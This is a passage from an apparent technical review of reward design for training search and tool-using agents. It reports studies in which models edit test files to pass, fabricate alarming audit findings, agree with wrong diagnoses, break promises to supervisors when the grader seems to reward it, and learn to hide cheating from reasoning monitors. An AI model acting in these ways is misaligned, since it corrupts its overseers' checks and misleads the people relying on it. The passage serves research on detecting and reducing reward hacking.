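| Retrieval only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Half exact match, half retrieval | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exact match with a charge of 0.05 per call | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | −1 |

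The retrieval rewards depend on whether any retrieved passage contains the stored answer. Jin and colleagues add the 0.1 bonus in the third row only when the answer is wrong. In the last row, a right answer earns 1 minus the charge and a wrong one earns −1.

The first three rewards give the useless search full marks, and the penalty per call lowers the reward equally for useful and useless searches. The two remaining rewards distinguish useful searches from useless ones, but rewarding retrieval alone gives "Sydney" full marks, and the half-and-half reward gives "Sydney" 0.5, the same as a right answer from memory. If these four attempts formed a GRPO group, the half-and-half reward would result in an advantage of +1.73 for the attempt that found Canberra in a passage and −0.58 for each of the other three, two of which gave the right answer.

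The useless search only wastes time on this question. But the model may learn to search carelessly and then rely on memory, which will fail on questions it can't answer that way.

### Poor searches after training on answers alone

In *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025), Wang, Wei and colleagues looked for such habits in agents trained only on exact match. They trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter instruct versions of Qwen2.5 with GRPO in Search-R1's setup and tested them on its seven question sets. They counted three faults: answering without a search, repeating a query, and making an invalid search, such as one with broken tags or an empty query. The smaller model showed at least one of these in 23.4% of its attempts.

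The smaller model's faulty attempts retrieved the stored answer 43.2% of the time, against 64.5% for its other attempts. The gap was wider in the larger model (37.4% against 67.9%). Part of this gap exists by definition, since an agent that never searches can't retrieve anything. Hard questions could also cause both repeated queries and failed retrieval. Wang and colleagues also report that the smaller model's accuracy was 19.8% on faulty attempts and 52.0% on the others. But those figures imply an overall accuracy of about 44.5%, and they report 36.0%, so the size of the accuracy gap is doubtful.

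Broken tags and repeated queries account for only a minority of the retrieval failures. They appeared in 33.3% of the smaller model's attempts that failed to retrieve the answer, and in 19.6% of the larger model's. In the rest, the agent wrote valid, distinct queries that didn't find the answer.

The proposed remedy, DeSA, trains the agent first to search and then to answer. In the first stage, the reward is 1 if any retrieved passage contains the stored answer and 0 otherwise, whatever the agent answers. In the second stage, the reward is exact match alone. The table gives results for the 3-billion-parameter model.

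| | Exact match only | DeSA, after first stage | DeSA, after second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with a fault | 23.4% | 14.6% | 7.0% |
| Attempts that retrieved the answer | 59.5% | 62.6% | 64.5% |
| Exact match | 36.0% | 29.2% | 40.3% |

The second stage does not reward searching, but it cut the faults by about half and slightly improved retrieval. An answer reward can therefore improve an agent's searches, at least when the agent already searches fairly well. This supports part of Jin and colleagues' argument, although Wang and colleagues present the experiment as evidence against relying on outcomes.

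Averaged over the seven question sets, DeSA scored 0.363 with the smaller model and 0.418 with the larger one. Exact match alone scored 0.336 and 0.396, the same as the scores Jin and colleagues had already published. Most of the smaller model's gain came from two sets of multi-step questions, Bamboogle (0.232 to 0.347) and 2WikiMultiHopQA (0.310 to 0.363), and its score on Natural Questions fell slightly.

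Wang and colleagues also tried deducting 0.2 in the first stage for attempts with a fault. This lowered the fault rate at the end of that stage from 14.6% to 5.1%, but it also lowered the final average from 0.363 to 0.347. Counting faults is useful for spotting problems, but this result suggests that the count makes a poor training target.

### Searches the agent could have skipped

An agent can also write good queries for facts it already knows. *Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter versions of Search-R1 and R1-Searcher did this on four sets of multi-step questions. At each search, the model was asked to answer its own query without searching, using only its memory and the preceding context. Search-R1 answered 27.7% of its queries correctly this way, and R1-Searcher 20.2%.

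These figures probably overstate the waste, because they rely on hindsight. Suppose a model would be right 60% of the time from memory and 90% of the time after searching. Searching every time is the better policy for accuracy, but this test would count 60% of the searches as avoidable, even though it may have been impossible to tell before searching which answers from memory were right.

Both agents also failed to search when they needed to. In steps without a search, Search-R1 produced wrong information 34% of the time and R1-Searcher 63%. Some of these errors may have come from faulty reasoning about passages the agent had already read, which another search wouldn't have fixed. But rates this high suggest that neither agent was good at judging when it needed to search.

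Wu and colleagues tried to fix this by rewarding a right answer only if the model had been confident in its search calls. If any token in a call had a probability below 0.4, the attempt earned nothing. In a 3-billion-parameter model already trained with Search-R1, the error rate in steps without a search fell from 42.0% to 34.7%, but the rate of avoidable searches barely changed (21.1% to 19.9%). The average exact match was 0.344, compared with 0.309 after further training on the ordinary reward. A model trained with the confidence rule from the start failed to learn to search.

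*SAAS* tracked how excess searching develops during training on an outcome reward. By step 50, the agent searched on nearly every question. The share of its searches made after it had already found enough evidence kept rising, eventually to about 50%. The same reward can also produce the attempts without a search that Wang and colleagues counted as a fault. This is because how strongly it encourages searching depends on how much searching helps a particular model on its training questions, and an unnecessary search barely lowers the reward.

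### Charging for each call

Excess calls are also common when the tool is a Python interpreter. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (April 2026), Zeng, You and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on worked examples, then used reinforcement learning with an outcome reward to train it on mathematics problems. During reinforcement learning, the model's calls on AIME problems rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per attempt.

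Some of that increase was probably useful, since accuracy on AIME 2024 was 40.0% for the trained model and 10.4% for the original. To find out how many of the calls the model needed, Zeng and colleagues continued training with a penalty of 0.05 per call, deducted only from the reward for correct answers. The model averaged 2.77 calls over this further training, compared with 6.83 under the outcome reward. The next table gives the test results.

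| Test | Accuracy, outcome only | Calls | Accuracy, with charge | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 92.3% | 2.2 | 92.4% | 0.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 4.5 | 35.8% | 2.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 8.6 | 24.2% | 2.5 |

On the easy problems, the model evidently needed almost none of its calls. The 4-point drop on AIME 2024 may mean it lost some useful calls, but with only 30 problems it could also be noise. A 32-billion-parameter model made about 60% fewer calls when they were penalised, and its average accuracy rose slightly.

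The charge is small enough to leave useful calls worthwhile. If a model is right with probability $p$ after $n$ calls, its expected reward is roughly

$$E[r] = p\,(1 - 0.05n) - (1 - p)$$

For a model with 50% accuracy after two calls, a third call raises the expected reward if it adds more than about 1.4 percentage points to the chance of a right answer. Without a penalty for the call, any improvement would be enough.

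Penalising tool calls in wrong answers as well can badly harm training. *SAAS* describes a run with a fixed penalty on searches, in which the agent stopped making searches it needed, scored below the agent trained on outcomes alone and collapsed at around step 250. GRPO's rescaling may have contributed. Unlike a penalty on correct answers alone, a penalty on all answers favours the attempt with the fewest searches even when every attempt at a question is wrong, so the model learns to search less on the questions it can't yet answer.

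*SAAS* addresses this by making some attempts at each question with the search engine switched off. If enough of them succeed, the model evidently knows the answer, and every search in a correct attempt reduces the reward. If none succeed but some attempts with the engine do, only searches beyond the fewest used in any correct attempt reduce the reward. Questions have to be reclassified during training because the model changes. The share it could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. The 7-billion-parameter agent trained this way reached 48.7% accuracy with 0.97 searches per question, compared with 42.9% and 1.25 for Search-R1.

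Larger commercial models make unnecessary calls too. Zeng and colleagues gave several of them a Python interpreter and looked at the GSM8K problems that each could solve at least half the time without it. Gemini 3 Pro Preview made 0.86 calls per problem, and its accuracy fell from 98.0% to 86.5%. GPT-5.2 made only 0.10 calls per problem, yet its accuracy fell from 99.3% to 95.0%. Bad calls alone can't easily explain a 4-point drop in a model that calls the tool so rarely, so something else probably contributed. The selection of problems may be one cause, since choosing those a model did well on without tools inflates its score without tools. Developers have since released stronger models, and these results are weak evidence about outcome rewards because the companies haven't published exactly how they trained the models.

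### Agents that stop too early

In some tasks the greater risk is that the agent gathers too little information. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a 4-billion-parameter medical model on simulated patients. The model could ask for one finding at a time, with a small penalty for each, before choosing an action such as emergency treatment. Training on the final outcome minus these penalties often raised the average reward while the model settled into asking a single question. For one high-risk patient with abdominal pain, the best possible strategy was to ask for four findings before choosing emergency treatment, but the trained model chose an action after one.

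The average can rise in this way because dangerous cases are rare. Suppose three more questions each deduct 0.02 points from the reward and change the decision in only one case in 50, where a mistake deducts 1 point. Skipping them avoids a deduction of 0.06 points per case but loses an average of 0.02 through mistakes, so training favours skipping them. The small penalty for a mistake is as much at fault as the lack of a process reward. A developer who cares about the rare case should deduct more than 3 points for a mistake there.

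Murphy and Saenz also gave the model credit for questions that reduced its uncertainty about the patient's condition. On the diagnostic task, this improved results on new cases across three training runs. Too much credit made the model ask too many questions, and the right amount of credit differed between tasks. Their findings on dangerous cases are much less certain, because the diagnostic test set had only two.

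### Reasoning that doesn't match the environment

A developer may also want to know whether the model's written reasoning reflects what its tools returned. In *RAGEN* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters on three simple games and a simulated online shop, prompting them to reason before each action. When the reward depended only on success at the task, the models produced reasoning that contradicted the state of the environment. In a box-pushing puzzle, a model might write that the box is above it when the box is to its left, and still make the right move.

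In other cases the models stopped reasoning and went straight to an action. The researchers suspect the games were simple enough to play without reasoning. A penalty of 0.1 for faulty format didn't prevent either problem, which is to be expected, since a thinking block can be well-formed and false. The result comes mostly from a tiny model that may have reasoned poorly from the start, so it's better evidence that outcome rewards fail to correct false reasoning than that they cause it.

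The follow-up, *RAGEN-2* (2026) by Wang, Gui and colleagues, describes a version of this problem that is harder to spot. The model's reasoning varies from one attempt to the next but has little to do with the question. They call this template collapse, and they test for it as follows:

1. They take the reasoning from attempts at a batch of questions, for example 64.
2. For each piece of reasoning, they compute how probable the model finds that text after each of the 64 questions.
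3. They check whether the question that actually produced the reasoning gives it the highest probability.

If the reasoning ignores the question, the check succeeds only one time in 64 (1.6%). A related measure of how much the reasoning depends on the question had a correlation of 0.39 with final performance. Entropy, the usual measure of variety in a model's output, had a slightly negative correlation with performance.

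Wang and colleagues think the collapse happens when all attempts at a question earn similar rewards. The model then learns little from the reward, while the KL penalty and a bonus for varied output still act on all its text, whatever the question. Training only on the questions with the most varied rewards made the reasoning depend more on the question and improved performance on several kinds of task.

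The test can detect one particular failure, but it can't establish that the reasoning is true or that the model relied on it. Reasoning that repeats the question and then misreads the search results would pass easily. A developer would still have to compare the reasoning with the tool results to find contradictions.

### When scoring the steps backfires

The best evidence for scoring only the answer comes from Jin and colleagues, who trained base models on exact match and a format reward, with and without the retrieval bonus. The table gives the models' average exact match on the seven question sets.

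| Model and algorithm | Without the bonus | With the bonus | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 0.389 | 0.340 | −0.049 |
| 3B, GRPO | 0.382 | 0.385 | +0.003 |
| 7B, PPO | 0.434 | 0.419 | −0.015 |
| 7B, GRPO | 0.420 | 0.410 | −0.010 |

Three of the four averages fell, and larger bonuses lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score further under PPO. Jin and colleagues conclude that the model already learns to write good queries from the outcome reward, and that the bonus may have restricted the model's searches.

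The experiment is good evidence against this particular bonus, but it doesn't establish that rewarding answers alone is enough. The bonus goes only to wrong answers, so it can't teach the model to prefer a right answer it found over one it guessed. It also narrows the gap in reward between right and wrong answers. A search for a famous name can earn the bonus by chance if the stored answer appears in a passage about something else.

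Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the timing of a retrieval reward matters. When they gave retrieval and exact match equal weight throughout training, the 3-billion-parameter instruct model averaged 0.350, compared with 0.336 for exact match alone and 0.363 for DeSA's two stages. In DeSA's first stage, accuracy peaked after about 50 steps and then fell abruptly, even though retrieval kept improving. Training in the second stage was slower and less stable when it started after this fall. As with format, a reward for the steps seems to be most useful early in training, before the model learns to increase that reward in ways that make its answers worse.

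Sun and Kazakov had a more extreme result with their step reward, which scored the calls and the reasoning as well as the answer. The trained model got 32.5% of the 3,531 test questions right, but only one of its correct answers was among the entities that the tool had returned. For each question, it made one call and then answered from memory. It always used the command that lists the relations leading out of an entity, which was the only command that never returned an empty result.

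The reward was meant to encourage tool use, but the model could easily satisfy some of its terms with a single safe call and earn the credit for the answer without using what the call returned. The correlation between total reward and correct answers stayed at 0.95 or higher throughout training, so the researchers could not have detected this problem from that correlation.

A step reward can also target a step that isn't limiting the agent's accuracy. Sun and Kazakov took their most accurate 7-billion-parameter agent and replaced the relation in every call with one from the correct path. Exact match rose by only 0.2 percentage points. Correcting the entities instead raised it by 0.4. The agent apparently had to get both right, over several calls, before its answers improved. A reward for choosing the correct relation would therefore have had little effect on its accuracy, even if the agent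 had learned to choose correctly every time.

### Testing an agent with and without its tools

Counting the answers that appear in tool results is a crude measure of tool use. The step-reward model relied on a command that returns relations, which could hardly ever have matched an answer. Sun and Kazakov therefore ran a more direct test, giving each model 16 attempts at each of 500 questions, with and without the tools, and counting a question as solved if any attempt was right.

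| Training | Change in questions solved when the model had tools |
|---|---|
| Step reward | −0.4 points |
| Command reward, step 100 | +14.2 points |
| Command reward with stronger KL penalty, step 400 | +11.4 points |

The step-reward model called its tools but solved no more questions with them than without them. Its exact-match score was almost the same as the command-reward model's at step 100 (32.5% and 32.2%), yet the command-reward model solved many more questions with its tools than without them. Two agents with nearly the same accuracy can therefore depend on their tools to very different degrees.

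The test also suggests that looking for the answer in the tool results misses much real tool use. For the most accurate 7-billion-parameter agent, only 5.8% of answers were both correct and present in the results. On a separate sample of 200 questions, that agent got 38.4% right on a single attempt with tools and 26.4% without, a difference of 12 points. Some of this difference could instead come from unfamiliarity, since a model trained to call tools may do badly without them.

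Using 16 attempts can also make a useful tool look nearly useless. If a tool raises the chance of a right answer from 20% to 60% per attempt, the chance of at least one right answer in 16 attempts rises only from 97% to almost 100%. A developer should therefore also compare single attempts, as Sun and Kazakov did for their most accurate agent.

Another check would be to leave the tools on but replace their results with those from an unrelated question. An agent that reads its search results should then change its answer, search again or say that it found nothing, while one that answers from memory would mostly give the same answer. The situation stays familiar because the agent still has its tools, and the check would have caught the agent in the Canberra example, whose answer didn't depend on the passages. A developer would need to use questions the model can't already answer, because on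 others a good agent might also be right to ignore irrelevant passages.

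## What follows for reward hacking and for the oversight of trained agents

Without a format reward, a model has one less way to score points for a wrong answer, but this doesn't necessarily make the agent safer. Training can change anything the reward doesn't score, including the reasoning text that people and monitoring programs read to find out what an agent is doing and why.

### Whether fewer reward terms mean less hacking

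Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, give an example of an extra reward term doing harm. They trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions in which the patient suggested a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. An answer earned 1 point if it agreed with a physician's answer, and 0.5 if it was wrong but agreed with the patient. The model learned to go along with wrong suggestions, much as a model can learn to earn format points for wrong answers.

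A model that accepted every suggestion would average a reward of 0.75, so answering independently would earn more only if the model was right more than about three-quarters of the time. Without the extra half point, accepting every suggestion would average 0.5, so a model that was right less than half the time would still earn more by agreeing.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found that a second reward term can also reduce hacking. They trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Their simplest reward, which they call "outcome-only", scores the structure of the output and never checks the answer, so it is closer to a format reward on its own. With this reward, a judge model classed 42.6% of the 2-billion-parameter model's outputs as reward hacking, mostly needless refusals. Adding a keyword comparison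 with a reference answer cut this to 25.5%. Adding a further term, which looked for keywords describing the image, raised it slightly to 27.7%. Adding terms therefore did not reliably reduce hacking, and it mattered more whether each term was hard to satisfy without doing the task.

A single pass-or-fail reward does not prevent reward hacking if the agent can access the program that computes it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding problems. The reward depended on passing tests, with no supervision of the steps, and both models learned to edit the test files. A search agent usually has no access to the stored answers, but a coding agent may work in the same folder as its tests. For such an agent, blocking access to the tests probably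 matters more than the choice of format reward.

A simple reward can also fail when the grader has to rely on the agent's own claims. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained an agent to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. They tried a score for how concerning the findings were and a pass-or-fail reward. The agent exploited both, by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it hadn't established. A reward based on comparing two investigations of the same model worked better. To keep false alarms low, they also had to include models with no hidden behaviours.

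### What happens to reasoning that the reward ignores

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known case of reasoning that became hard to read. It often mixed Chinese and English within the same piece of reasoning, even though part of its reward was for putting the reasoning between thinking tags, so such a reward evidently isn't enough to prevent language mixing. The Mistral-7B model in SimpleRL-Zoo, which had no format reward, also mixed languages.

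When DeepSeek trained the later DeepSeek-R1, it added a language consistency reward, which is the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the intended language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the intended language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}$$

The language-consistency reward is the share of words in the target language, so if the target is English and 180 of 200 words are in English, the reward is 0.9. DeepSeek tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model. The reward kept the language stable during training, whereas the language became less consistent over time without it. Accuracy in mathematics was about the same, but coding got slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people find the reasoning easier to read when the language is consistent.

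Mixing languages doesn't have to help much for training to spread it. Suppose 10% of attempts mix languages, and each update raises the probability of those attempts by 1% relative to the rest. The odds of mixing are then multiplied by 1.01 each time:

$$\frac{T_n}{1-T_n} = \frac{0.1}{0.9} \times 1.01^n$$

where $T_n$ is the share of attempts that mix languages after $n$ updates. The share rises to about 23% after 100 updates and 69% after 300. The same formula works in reverse for a habit that makes success slightly less likely. Mixing could also spread through the trait hitchhiking that Soubki and colleagues simulated, if it merely tended to accompany right answers.

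Tang and colleagues found similar problems in their much larger models, even though they rewarded a strict format. Straightforward training produced reasoning that was repetitive, badly structured and hard for people to follow. They therefore took the shortest correct attempt at each problem, had the model identify and cut redundant parts, and fine-tuned the original base model on the edited attempts before continuing with reinforcement learning.

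They report that their final trillion-parameter model reasons clearly and concisely, and they attribute several of its habits, including structured formatting, to scale and reinforcement learning. But the editing step selected directly for brevity, so the result is weak evidence that an outcome reward alone produces readable reasoning. They measured readability in two ways: a judge model compared two pieces of reasoning for coherence and clarity, and a weaker model was fine-tuned on the reasoning to see how much it improved. The second test is harder to pass with good style alone, but neither can show that the reasoning led the model to its answer.

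Reasoning can also be readable but hard to interpret. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models near the end of a long reinforcement-learning run speculated at length about how their work would be graded. This sometimes made it hard to tell whether a model thought it was in training or in a safety test.

A model can also act on such thoughts without writing them down. Højmark and colleagues tested an early and a late checkpoint from the same run, part of the training of OpenAI's o3, on tasks designed to bring out this behaviour. The models reasoned openly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%, so at least 7% of the transcripts contained such an action without any written reasoning about the grader. An overseer who relied on the reasoning would have missed the motive in those cases.

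### Checking for thinking tags and rewarding what they contain

A check for thinking tags helps an overseer find the reasoning, but it doesn't test what the tags contain, so there's little reason to expect it to improve the reasoning. When Yao and colleagues rewarded only format on questions about charts, the reward rose to 4.7 times its initial value, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times. Their format rule covered more than thinking tags, so a cleaner test would train the same model with and without a tag reward and compare the quality of its reasoning.

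Rewarding the contents of the reasoning gives a developer more influence over it, but can train a model to write reasoning that only looks good. The language consistency reward, for instance, gives a full score to an English sentence whether or not it is true. Yao and colleagues saw a related problem when they rewarded models for citing visual evidence. A keyword check led to more hacking than rewarding the answer alone, because a model could name plausible objects without looking for them. In their chart task, a judge model that could see the image reduced the hacking.

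Penalising bad thoughts is riskier for oversight than a language reward. Wong and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which a model penalised for reasoning about cheating could stop writing about it but keep cheating. That would leave the developer with less evidence of the problem. A language reward doesn't create this danger so directly, since a model can describe its cheating in good English.

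Leaving the reasoning out of the reward doesn't fully protect it either. Drori and colleagues (2026), cited by Wong and colleagues, found that penalties on the output alone can make the reasoning less revealing. This is plausible because an outcome reward reinforces the whole attempt, including the reasoning. If innocent-sounding reasoning tends to come before outputs that pass inspection, training will make that reasoning more common. A tag check seems relatively harmless because the model can satisfy it without hiding anything.

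### Models that learn to please the grader

Højmark and colleagues studied a deeper version of reward hacking, in which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a model that tries to please its grader and one that does what its developers want behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right things. They separated the two by changing the model's beliefs:

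1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one behaviour and another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behaviour. The more the behaviour followed the grader's supposed preference, the more reward-seeking the model.

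The documents described what each party wanted but not how any model had behaved, so that the model couldn't imitate an example. The researchers first tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. The method identified the right party in most cases, although the model trained to please users often still favoured the grader.

They then applied it to four checkpoints from the o3 run, which had no safety training. On coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks, the later checkpoints followed the grader more than the earlier ones did. Behaviour changed much less across checkpoints in conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

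One test of honesty required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then to choose between keeping the promise and finishing the job. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. The 9% rate is therefore more striking, and suggests that the checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on whether it expected honesty to be rewarded.

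The two models that Redwood Research had trained also followed the grader's supposed preference more than the original models did. On short Python tasks, the average effect of that preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. Both were trained with a plain outcome reward that had a loophole, so this is some evidence that a simple reward is not enough to keep a model's aims simple.

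The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. This is a reason to be cautious about generalising from o3. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a poor setup could produce a null result on a new model.

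Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a more general mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a given amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis using a toy model in which reward-seeking reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate after training, if the training is varied enough. If this is right, a small agent trained only to answer factual questions has less to gain from reasoning about graders than a model trained on thousands of different tasks.

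Neither the o3 experiments nor the framework isolates the effect of a format reward. A format rule gives the model one more feature of the grader to learn about, but the prompt usually states the rule, so a model can comply by following instructions. The prompt doesn't mention quirks in answer matching, such as accepting any text that contains the stored answer, and a model that exploits one has learned something about the grader that the developer never asked for. A developer could test the effect of a format reward by training two copies of a model, one with the reward and one without, and measuring both with Højmark and colleagues' method. That would be expensive, since they fine-tuned 36 models for each o3 checkpoint in the coding-style experiment alone.

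### Using a monitor during training

Some developers monitor for reward hacking during training, using either a language model that reads each attempt or a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activity. Wong and colleagues tested both kinds of monitor on three tasks with known loopholes, including the medical one. In their coding task, deducting points whenever the monitor detected a hack usually failed because the model learned to hack in ways that the monitor missed.

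A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes did at least as well as real ones, even when the real ones started out at least as accurate. A model can learn to exploit a mistake that the monitor makes every time, but not a random one. The same reasoning applies to answer matching, because a program that accepts a padded answer once will accept it every time. Even a rare flaw can therefore become important after thousands of updates.

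Stronger penalties suppressed more hacking but also put more pressure on the model to evade the monitor. Dropping suspicious attempts from training, instead of penalising them, stopped the model from disguising its internal activity, although some hacking continued. When the monitor was a language model, dropping attempts had no advantage over penalising them, and more capable judges were harder to fool.

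Even without a monitor, training on easier problems made reward hacking less common. All ten runs on the hardest coding problems ended in reward hacking, compared with six of ten on the easiest. Wong and colleagues think that a model that often succeeds honestly has less to gain from the loophole. They didn't compare training with and without the format term in their coding reward, so their findings don't settle the dispute over format. They also trained the model without written reasoning, so the experiments can't show how a monitor would affect that reasoning.

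*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes another way to use a monitor. When the monitor detects a hack, training changes only a designated set of the model's parameters, which the developer removes after training. In tests on small models, this prevented hacks, including some the monitor had missed, while the model still learned the task.

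### What to measure besides the reward

A rising reward can't show whether a model is exploiting the grader, changing something the reward doesn't measure, or heading for a collapse. Six other measurements cover most of the failures in search agents.

| Measurement | Failures it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Parse rate (share of attempted calls the program can read) | Format drift and format collapse | Well-formed calls that do nothing useful |
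| Answer rate (share of attempts with a readable final answer) | Answer avoidance, missing answer tags, attempts that run out of turns | Guesses by an agent that should have abstained |
| Calls per question | Agents that stop searching or search too much | Whether the calls help |
| Accuracy with and without tools | Decorative tool use | Bad calls on some questions that good calls on others outweigh |
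| Tool errors in rewarded trajectories | Faulty calls that training reinforces | Valid calls that find the wrong information |
| Manual reading | Garbled text, empty or false reasoning, unexpected exploits | Rare behaviour and motives the model doesn't write down |

The parse rate is easy to compute wrongly. Suppose an agent attempts 200 searches and leaves the closing tag off 80 of them. If the program logs only the searches it recognises, the log will contain 120 valid calls and no errors. Counting opening tags gives the correct parse rate of 60%. If the agent stops writing search tags altogether, there is nothing to parse, and the problem shows up only as a drop in calls per question.

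The answer rate helps explain a change in accuracy. An agent that scores 0.40 on exact match may answer 80% of questions and get half of those right, or answer half and get 80% right. The first agent needs better answers, while the second needs to finish more of its attempts, unless it is deliberately skipping questions it would get wrong.

The number of tool calls can change a lot while the reward rises smoothly. *SciLENS* (2026) trained a scientific research agent with a reward that combined several criteria. The agent started at about 48 tool calls per attempt, briefly made fewer, then made more, and finally used them more sparingly. The reward did not reflect these changes, rising steadily until it levelled off. The changes may all have been improvements, but an agent that was learning to stop using its tools could show the same early dip. Comparing accuracy with and without the tools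 would help distinguish the two cases.

Tool errors in rewarded trajectories need a separate count, because training reinforces those trajectories. Suppose 10% of calls fail in correct attempts and 30% fail in wrong ones, with the same number of calls in each attempt. If accuracy rises from 40% to 70% and those failure rates stay the same, the overall error rate falls from 22% to 16%. That drop would look like cleaner tool use, but it would come entirely from the larger share of correct attempts.

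Manual reading is slow, but it can reveal problems that nobody thought to count, such as the garbled text in Ring-Zero. If a fault affects 1% of attempts, a random sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one example, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. It makes sense to take much of the sample from the rewarded attempts and to compare the reasoning with what the tools returned.

As with the fault counts in the DeSA experiments, these measurements are most useful if the developer keeps them out of the reward.

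Testing only the finished model can miss a problem or find it too late. Writing about cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of such severe misalignment. It has since added a test in which the agent faces a security challenge it can't solve within the permitted limits, and it is trying to fix or remove training tasks that encourage misbehaviour. An equivalent test for a search agent would use a question whose answer isn't in the search index. The developer could then see whether the agent reports that it found nothing, keeps searching until its turns run out, or invents a source.
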